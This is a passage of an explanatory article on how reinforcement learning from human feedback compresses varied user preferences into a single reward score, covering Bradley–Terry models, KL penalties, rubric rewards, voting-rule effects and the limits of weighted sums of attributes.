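# User control over language model outputs and the limits of a single reward score

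## How a language model learns from one reward score

A large language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word fragment, picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating until the response ends. Developers first train it to predict text, much of it from the web. This teaches it to continue a document, which is not the same as answering a question. Post-training then shifts the probabilities towards responses that people find useful. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a scoring system gives each response a single number, the scalar reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

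Users of chat models do not all want the same response. A programmer may want three lines of code without the explanation a student wants. A nurse needs fewer warnings about a drug than a worried parent does. Products let users adjust responses with controls such as written instructions, preset personalities and sliders. How much these controls can change a response depends partly on how training used the single reward score.

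### Comparisons and the reward model

Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing it, and much easier than writing a formula for "good", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices to train a model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which popularised the method, people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and marked the clip they liked better.

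Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the procedure to general text requests and built OpenAI's InstructGPT from the older GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers used those pairs to train a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to predict how good a response is. This reward model was a language model with its last layer changed so that it took in a prompt and a response and produced one number.

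A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the number to the comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work the same way, converting the difference between two players' Elo points into the chance that one beats the other.

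Suppose someone asks how long boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Response A is two sentences long and scores 1.5, while response B fills a page and scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and no gap would give 0.50. For each recorded choice, the reward model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

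The predictions in this scheme depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same question. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the egg question would not change any prediction. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and it can't be meaningfully compared with the score of an answer to a different question.

The data also doesn't record why a judge made a choice. A judge may pick A because it is short, or because B got the number of days wrong, and the reward model receives the same data in both cases. Someone still has to decide which good qualities take priority when they conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, then asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Choices like these set the trade-off between helpfulness and caution before anyone uses the model. The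 contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Where judges disagree, a single fitted score merges their views in a way that Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider opaque or flawed.

### Raising the score without straying too far

Once the reward model exists, training can continue without the judges. The language model being trained is now called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

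A policy that chases the score alone runs into trouble, because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of response it saw in its own training. Push far enough and the policy finds odd text that scores well and reads badly, or it collapses onto a few stock answers. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

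maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

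new probability of a response = reference probability × exp(score/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In a version of the egg example, the reference model writes the short response A 20% of the time and the long response B the other 80%. The scores are still 1.5 and 0.5.

| Penalty strength β | Probability of A after training | Probability of B after training |
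|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The score hardly matters under a strong penalty, but under a weak one, a response that would beat another in only 73 of 100 comparisons almost entirely replaces it. Because training multiplies the reference model's probabilities, it redistributes probability among responses that model could already produce. At β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a score about 14 points higher to become as likely as one that the reference model gives nearly every time.

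Nobody can compute Z for a real model because it is a sum over every possible text, so developers approximate the solution by sampling. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution but represents the scalar reward through the policy itself instead of a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the equation so that the score of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in scores, so the constant cancels and DPO can fit the policy directly to the recorded choices.

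*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes leaving out the KL penalty as common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. Without the penalty, the solution above no longer describes where training is heading. Taken literally, it would put all the probability on the top-scoring response when β = 0, but limits on the size of each update and the decision when to stop presumably keep the policy from getting there. However, *DéjàQ* (2026), which generates training problems for mathematics, still includes the β penalty in its objective.

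### Checks and rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, much of the reward came from sources other than human comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only these checks. Every training prompt had an unambiguous test, so the developers saw no need for a reward model, whose errors might have outweighed the useful feedback.

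Most requests can't be checked automatically. For these, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt, and have another language model judge whether the response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for questions in medicine and science. In one version of their method, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Under this formula, an automatic check is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

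The rubric's weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a response that meets only the essential one scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. A response that meets only the other two also scores 0.5. The judge records which criteria each response met, but the policy learns only from the score, which is the same for both.

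Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. This removes the hand-set weights, but the reward is still a single number. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

Grading of this kind is cheap, which helps to explain its spread. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of grading 1,000 medical tasks at $0.45 with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across medical, legal and financial tasks, models trained with the cheap judge scored, on average, within about one point out of 100 of those trained with the best judge tested. However, the researchers singled out the cheap judge after seeing the results, and training with some very weak judges did real damage.

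Developers also add scores that are already sums to other scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on models that write research reports, uses a weighted sum in which the rubric score counts for 0.5, format and citations for 0.2 each, and the use of search for 0.1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) likewise combines rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks into one reward, and cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that such signals matter in large-scale training.

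Easy criteria such as fluency and format reach their ceiling early in training. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that, under fixed weights, a polished response can then outscore one that does what the prompt required. Its method shifts weight during training towards the criteria that the policy still fails. This beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 pairings of model and benchmark, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average depending on the model. However, the weights change with the progress of training, not with a user's wishes, and each response still receives a single score.

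*Open Rubric System* (2026) tries to avoid compressing judgments into a single score by replacing the learned scoring function with a judge that reasons about pairs of responses under an explicit set of principles. But an algorithm like GRPO needs one number per response to determine which responses to make more likely, so the judge's verdicts must still be converted into numbers at some point.

### Short and complete

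A user may want answers that are both short and complete. Brevity and completeness are attributes, which are properties of a response that one can score separately. Each attribute has a weight, a number for how much it counts, and the weights usually sum to one. Multiplying each attribute score by its weight and adding the results gives a weighted sum, which can serve as a scalar reward. Here are four possible answers to one question, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

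| Answer | Brevity | Completeness | Reward at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward at 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward at 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.45 |
| One tight paragraph | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.70** | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| A full page | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.35 | **0.88** |
| A rambling half page | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The rambling half page is a plain mistake, because the tight paragraph is both shorter and more complete. None of the other three beats another on both counts. Together they form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one attribute means worsening another. Replacing the half page with the paragraph helps anyone who cares about these two attributes. Moving along the front helps some users and costs others, and the weights decide where training ends up. A developer who fixes them at 0.5 and 0.5 favours the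 paragraph for everybody, including the commuter who wanted one sentence. (Weighted sums also have limits as a way of exploring a front, which are a matter of geometry.)

Real training runs show the same pattern. *Olmo 3* extended the reinforcement learning of its largest reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. The score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows explicit constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model rates general chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Neither version is better on both tests, so the choice between them depends on what one wants from the model.

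Three things can go wrong for a user who wants short, complete answers, and each requires different evidence. First, training on a single score may have discarded the distinctions this user cares about. Preference data and some mathematics can show how much information is lost. Second, a control may not produce what the user requests. The user might ask for half the original length and get two thirds, or get half the length but lose accuracy. Both failures can be measured from the outputs without asking for anyone's opinion. Third, the control may work but the user may set it wrongly. People who ask for brevity may still choose the longer answer when they see both, in which case a slider that shortens answers exactly as requested would give them responses they like less.

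## What one score loses when users disagree

A reward model gives a response the same score no matter who asked for it. Suppose people ask for the dose of a common painkiller, and there are three possible answers. Answer A gives only the dose, B adds one sentence of caution, and C adds a page of warnings. 60% of users want as little caution as possible, so they rank A over B over C. The other 40% want some caution and prefer too much to none, so they rank B over C over A.

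A developer shows these users each pair of answers equally often and fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. The best fit gives B a score of 0.31, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.24. B comes first, although 60% of users prefer A to B.

| Pair | Users who pick the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
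| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the fit has two numbers to adjust and three percentages to match. It can't match all three, so it matches each answer's average win rate instead. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% (the average of 40% and 100%) and C wins 20%. The predictions in the right-hand column give the same three averages.

If the developer had never sampled answer C, the ranking would depend only on the comparison between A and B, and A would come first, even though no user would have changed their mind about either answer.

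### Reward training as a voting rule

The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, ranks options by their average result against all rivals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward training ranks responses by Borda count when the data has "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who was judging.

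*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, no small change to one response's score reduces the total penalty, so the average win rate that the scores predict for each response must equal its actual average win rate. The predicted average rises with the score, so a response with a higher actual average must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons per prompt and has to generalise from them, so it follows the Borda count only approximately.

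Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, answer A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head to head, and the Borda count can pass over such an option. But 40% of users rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options, and report the classic complaint that this helps bland options against distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that a chat model may feel like "the safe average" because of the mathematics of the training loss as well as deliberate safety training.

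Every voting rule has such problems. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks A against B using only people's preferences between A and B, it always copies one particular person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

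Developers therefore choose a voting rule, whether or not they realize it, and small technical decisions can change which one. Many take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the size of the majority. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the painkiller example, the Copeland rule puts A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports Hollender and Kraiczy's finding that changing how much each comparison counts in the Bradley–Terry loss can also restore agreement with majorities.

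The result also depends on which answers are sampled, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer and the Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the developer samples four versions of the bare answer A, along with one B and one C, and users split evenly between the versions of A. Each version of A now wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A ranks first because the sample includes four versions of it.

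Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how their choices will be used can also gain by misreporting them. If the 60% who want the bare dose pretend to prefer the page of warnings to the single sentence, B's average drops from 70% to 40% and A wins.

Hidden context can come from different judging criteria as well as different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which raters judged half of the response pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and measured how often the harmful response outscored a safe one. The rate was 52% after training on the helpfulness half, 4% after training on the harmlessness half and 25% after training on both. To reduce it, they predicted a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the criteria conflict,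 and judged the response by the low end of its range. One version cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method detects disagreement and favors safer responses, but it doesn't identify which answer a particular user wants.

### How training enlarges a majority

The reward model retains some information about the minority's preferences, because a 60/40 split produces a smaller gap in scores than a 90/10 split. Training the policy then removes much of this information.

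With only two responses, if a share p of users prefers the first, the fitted gap in scores is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With penalty strength β, training then multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β). If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the result is

odds of the majority response after training = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If users split 60/40 between two responses, the odds in favor of the majority response start at 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, to about 58 to 1, so the policy picks the majority response 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this effect and gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

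| Users who prefer the majority response | Policy picks it at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Combined with the Borda count, this has a large effect in the painkiller example. At β = 0.1 and with an even reference model, the policy gives answer B about 95% of the time if the comparisons included answer C, but answer A about 98% of the time if they didn't.

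These figures describe the exact solution of the training problem. Real training stops short of it, and a reference model that strongly favours the minority response would slow the shift. Dropping the penalty, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, removes this slowing effect.

Enlarging a majority can be useful. If 60% of judges pick the correct answer and 40% pick the wrong one by mistake, users are better off with a policy that gives the correct answer 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues concede this, and note that raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs in the dataset they used, much of it probably because of random error. But the data doesn't show which disagreements are mistakes and which are differences in taste.

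Their own method splits the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy near the reference model and one that keeps its responses varied. With the right setting, a 60/40 split among users becomes a 60/40 split in the responses, apart from the influence of the reference model. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, this produced more varied responses with less loss of quality than the usual method of sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. Quality still fell when they increased variety far enough.

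Giving each answer in proportion to how many users prefer it is fairer across a population, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy which always gives the same answer can't reflect a lack of consensus. But proportional responses do little for an individual. If 60% of users want only the dose, a nurse who wants that would get it 60% of the time, and so would a worried parent who doesn't.

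### An impossibility theorem and its remedy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to prove that a single reward can't serve every group. They divide the population into groups, each with its own reward function, and define a group's alignment gap as the difference between how well the best policy for that group would serve it and how well the single-reward policy does. Their theorem puts a floor under the gap:

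gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

Here η is the group's share of the population, and ε measures how unusual the group is. Specifically, ε is how much further the group's preferences lie from some other group's than any remaining group's preferences do. The constants λ, L and D depend on the policy and on how the model represents responses. The floor is higher for smaller or more unusual groups.

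The proof assumes that each group's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of bounded features, the data is unlimited, every response keeps at least some minimum probability, and one group is further from the rest than any other. It also assumes that a single reward can exactly reproduce the blended preferences of all the groups, which was impossible for the three painkiller answers. The last step mistakenly leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared, although the gap depends on the square of the distance between two rewards. Squaring it lowers the floor on the gap but doesn't change the direction of the bound. "Impossibility" here means that the gap can't be zero for an unusual group, which is unsurprising, and a developer can't tell from the theorem whether the gap is large enough to matter.

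In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-4 played two groups of users, one that wanted answers an elementary school pupil could understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from guessing.

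Their remedy has two stages. An algorithm first sorts users into clusters. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each training step then raises the reward of the cluster that the current policy serves worst. The "max-min" in the title refers to this maximising of the minimum reward across clusters.

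In the same school-and-PhD test, the policy trained this way beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's. A policy trained with a single reward learned from the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, so differences of a few points mean little, but the two policies differed by 15 points by the minority's standard.

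Finding the worst-served cluster is difficult because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so we must decide how to line up two clusters' scales before comparing their rewards. The method also still produces one policy for everybody. It moves the compromise towards the minority but gives no user a way to ask for something else.

### How far tastes differ among real users

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much real users disagree, which simulated groups with opposite wishes can't show. It uses votes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. The data are 128,317 English-language comparisons of 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. The researchers recorded thirteen features of each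 response's style, including length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. GLM 5.2, a language model, rated each response's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Ratings from a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell in the same band (low, middling or high) for 81% of responses.

Their choice model extends the Bradley–Terry model. A response's value to a user is a weighted sum of its accuracy and style features, plus a fixed effect for the model that wrote it. The weights represent the user's tastes, which can shift with the prompt. As before, the difference in value between two responses gives the probability of choosing one, but users can also choose "both bad". An ordinary reward model would fit a single taste for emoji, while this one fits an average taste and a spread around it. Because Arena rarely links votes to the same person, the researchers estimated how tastes vary across the population without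 estimating any individual's tastes.

Accuracy mattered most. A user with average tastes would pick a response rated 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one rated 3 in 73% of cases. The gain from a 7 to a perfect 10 was smaller, at 57%. In style, the averages hide a lot of disagreement:

| Feature | How often the average user picks the response that has it | Users with the opposite taste |
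|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 52% | 46% |
| A table | 54% | 42% |
| Greater length (by one standard deviation) | 60% | 9% |

The average user slightly likes emoji, yet 46% of users dislike them. Preferences for links vary even more. A single score would treat emoji as a slight plus for everyone, which describes few people. Users agree more about length, with over 90% leaning the same way. In the model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight, but this partly reflects an assumption that nobody prefers errors. A model without that assumption fits the data equally well, with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers.

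Fradkin and colleagues then asked what a company could gain by using this information. They collected one response from each of ten models to each of 4,916 prompts and drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated range of tastes. They compared a router, a program that chooses which model's response to show, with a baseline that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user.

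| What the user receives | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| The best of ten responses for the average user | 54% |
| The best of ten responses for this user, with tastes known | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a written preamble about the user's tastes | 68% |
| The best of six models' responses, with and without a preamble | 77% |

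A router given the prompt and all ten responses, but no information about the user, kept the baseline for 61% of prompts and won 54% of the time. Adding the user's tastes raised the win rate to 65% and accounted for 69% of the total gain in value, even though the models the router then chose averaged 63 on a benchmark index where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70. If each user had to use one model for everything, 53% of them would be better served by something other than the average user's top choice.

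Much of the gain came from having several responses to choose from. When the router picked from ten responses all by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it still won 61% of the time. But generating ten responses to show one takes a lot of compute, and choosing a model in advance worked much less well. A router that did this using the prompt and tastes learned from 40 past choices won only 54% of the time.

The researchers tested how well the router learns users' tastes by simulating 200 users who compared pairs of responses. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between routing on the prompt alone and routing with perfect knowledge of the user, and 40 comparisons closed 58%.

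The preamble was the simplest method. For each of 100 simulated users, the researchers turned the user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as to keep the answer short or leave out links, and put them before the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses then won 68% of the time when judged by that user's tastes, compared with 65% for the ten-model router on the same prompts. They won only 49% of the time against ordinary Gemini responses when judged by the average user's tastes, so the gain did not extend to the average user. When the tastes were learned from 40 comparisons instead of known exactly, the preamble kept 63% of its gain.

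The users in these comparisons were simulated, though, and the win rates are predictions from the same choice model that supplied their tastes. When a preamble includes a request for links because a simulated user likes them, the choice model counts every link in the response's favor, whether or not the link works. Links made up 42% of the preamble's gain. If links had no value, the preamble would win 61% of the time and the router 64%.

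The spread of tastes may also reflect individuals wanting different things at different times. When votes aren't linked to users, one person who wants a table on Monday and plain prose on Tuesday looks the same as two people with opposite tastes. Fradkin and colleagues can't separate these cases, and all their results on routing, learning and preambles assume that each person's tastes stay the same. If much of the variation comes from individuals changing their preferences, past choices predict less and a fixed preference setting would often be wrong. Attempts to use real individuals' data have mostly found small gains. Arena's visitors may also differ from other users, and newer models have overtaken all ten in the test, so the exact percentages will go out of date sooner than the finding that people disagree about style.

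### Whether the average is good enough

A single reward score doesn't necessarily track average user satisfaction. This is one problem for a developer who argues that no default suits everyone and that a response that pleases the average user is good enough for most people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, lowers satisfaction by 1 point for the 80% of users who find it boring and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Including it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores that answer higher, and at β = 0.1 the trained policy would mention the grant about once in a million responses. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly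 they prefer it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that for this reason no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. They also proved that the reward model's ranking does match the average when disagreement is equally random for every response. That is plausible when disagreement comes from slips of attention, but less so when it comes from differences in income.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how large this loss can be. Standard training, they write, serves a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, for the worst possible population. Distortion depends on how reliably people choose the response they like better. If satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, users pick a response worth 1 over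 a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, and each user supplies one comparison, there are populations for which every method reaches at most about 40% of the best achievable average.

As people's choices become more reliable, the distortion from standard reward training grows at least twice as fast as the unavoidable minimum, and it grows exponentially when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. An alternative called Nash learning reaches the minimum in both cases. It uses no scores and trains the policy to do as well as possible against whichever rival policy would beat it most often. These worst-case results show that the average is not guaranteed, but they don't show that today's chat models miss it badly.

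The reply is stronger for ordinary questions of style. The router in Fradkin and colleagues' study lost to the best average model 35% of the time, even with perfect information about a simulated user's tastes and ten responses to choose from. Most users want accurate answers and most lean towards longer ones, so a single score can serve them reasonably well on both. It does badly on features such as emoji and tables, where users divide almost evenly, and on matters like the grant, where a few people have much more at stake than the rest.

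The preamble result also suggests that instructions can correct a poor default. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten models for the average user, and a few lines of instruction changed its style towards what particular users were predicted to like. A model trained towards an average can evidently still respond in other ways when a user asks.

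## What a weighted sum of attributes can and cannot express

Suppose a developer trained a model for one person only. Nobody else's tastes would interfere, and the person could say how much each attribute counts. A weighted sum would turn those statements into a reward. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, give the usual form for language models:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₖ × scoreₖ

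The ratio between two weights determines how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in the other. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity, a response that loses 0.1 in accuracy keeps the same score if it gains 0.4 in brevity. Some ordinary preferences don't fit this formula, even when the person knows exactly what they want.

### Weights depend on scales

Suppose one program scores accuracy from 0 to 1, another scores brevity from 0 to 10, and a user wants both to count equally.

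| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward at equal weights | Reward after dividing brevity by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 4 | 2.45 | **0.65** |
| Terse | 0.5 | 5 | **2.75** | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the terse answer scores higher on the original scales but lower once brevity also runs from 0 to 1, even though neither the answers nor the person's wishes have changed. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the units, and neither does a slider marked "50% brevity".

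Training can produce this distortion even when both scores have sensible units. GRPO, which compares several responses to one prompt, takes each response's total reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attribute's influence on the result depends on its own spread. If two equally weighted attributes vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the training signal has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. In a three-reward example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), the reward with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the variance of the total.

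Ichihara and colleagues also trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the plain sum of a translation accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its translations was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. Two other models trained on the same sum were still better overall than before training.

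To fix this, the study standardised each attribute separately before adding them. The Llama model then gained slightly on both scores and won 69% of its comparisons. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the same method, but starts from a different problem. When GRPO compares two responses and the worse one meets neither of two criteria, the training signal is no stronger if the better one meets both than if it meets only one. Standardising each criterion first doubles the signal when the better response meets both. On a mathematics test, this method raised one small model's accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points over GRPO and kept more answers within a length limit.

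Standardising each attribute separately makes the units irrelevant, but the weights still have no fixed meaning, because the exchange rate between attributes depends on which responses the policy happened to generate. The careful and terse answers above tie, because each leads on one attribute and standardisation discards the size of the lead. In a larger group where every response has nearly the same length, a difference of a few words can count as much as a serious gap in accuracy.

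Some developers instead choose the weight based on the ranges of the scores. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on models that search for information, adds a bonus for finding useful documents to a score for the final answer. Both range from 0 to 1, so giving the bonus a weight of 0.25 ensures that a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, however good the wrong one's search was. But when two answers' scores are close, such as 0.5 and 0.6, a good enough search can still put the lower-scoring answer ahead.

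### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose brevity and detail are scored on the same scale and there are three possible responses. One scores 1 for brevity and 0 for detail, another scores 0 for brevity and 1 for detail, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. None beats another on both attributes, so all three are on the Pareto front.

No choice of weights makes the compromise the best response. Its weighted sum is always 0.45, while the two extremes score w and 1 − w, where w is the weight on brevity, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more. On a graph with one attribute on each axis, the compromise lies just below the straight line between the extremes, in a dent in the front. A weighted sum can select points where the front bulges outwards, such as the tight paragraph in the earlier example of short and complete answers, but never one inside a dent. The survey *Gradient-Based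 Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the standard limitation of the method.

A slider would behave like a switch. The user would get the detailed response at every setting below 0.5 and the brief one at every setting above it, but never a response in between.

Chebyshev scoring (also spelled Tchebycheff) removes the dent problem. It measures how far a response falls short of an ideal point, here a score of 1 on both attributes, and multiplies each shortfall by that attribute's weight. The larger weighted shortfall becomes the response's score, and the lowest score wins. At equal weights, each extreme scores 0.5 and the compromise scores 0.275, so the compromise wins. It also wins at any other weight on brevity between about 0.36 and 0.64, which gives the slider a middle setting.

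Chebyshev scoring requires a developer to know or guess the ideal point. Because the score depends on a maximum, it also has sharp corners, which slow down methods that follow its slope. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which tests policies on allocation problems, got its most reliable results on heavily dented fronts from a version with smoothed corners, but had to estimate the ideal point during training. Chebyshev scoring is also not always better than a weighted sum. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the two in simple simulated environments, and each did better in one of two experiments. Many different weights also led to solutions the researchers had already found.

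The policy can also choose at random between the brief response and the detailed one, giving each half the time. Its average scores are then 0.5 and 0.5, better than the compromise on both attributes. If only averages matter, such mixtures do at least as well as any response the weighted sum cannot select, so nothing is lost by using the weighted sum. But a user reads one response at a time, and someone who wants a medium-length answer is not helped by sometimes getting a brief one and sometimes a detailed one.

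The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model also makes the trained policy mix its responses to some extent. If the weights are equal and the reference model gives all three responses the same probability, then at a penalty strength of 0.1 the policy would produce each extreme 38% of the time and the compromise 23% of the time. At a strength of 0.01, it would produce the compromise about 0.3% of the time.

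How often real Pareto fronts have dents is an empirical question. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which is about improving the software around AI agents, notes that the issue matters only when the objectives conflict. On one of its benchmarks, the last round of the search ended with a single design that was best on both objectives.

### Minimum requirements

People often express a priority as a minimum, as in "keep it as short as you can, but never let accuracy fall below 0.8."

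| Question | Full answer (accuracy, brevity) | Short answer (accuracy, brevity) | Choice under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.95, 0.3 | 0.85, 0.7 | Short |
| Drug interaction | 0.85, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.7 | Full |

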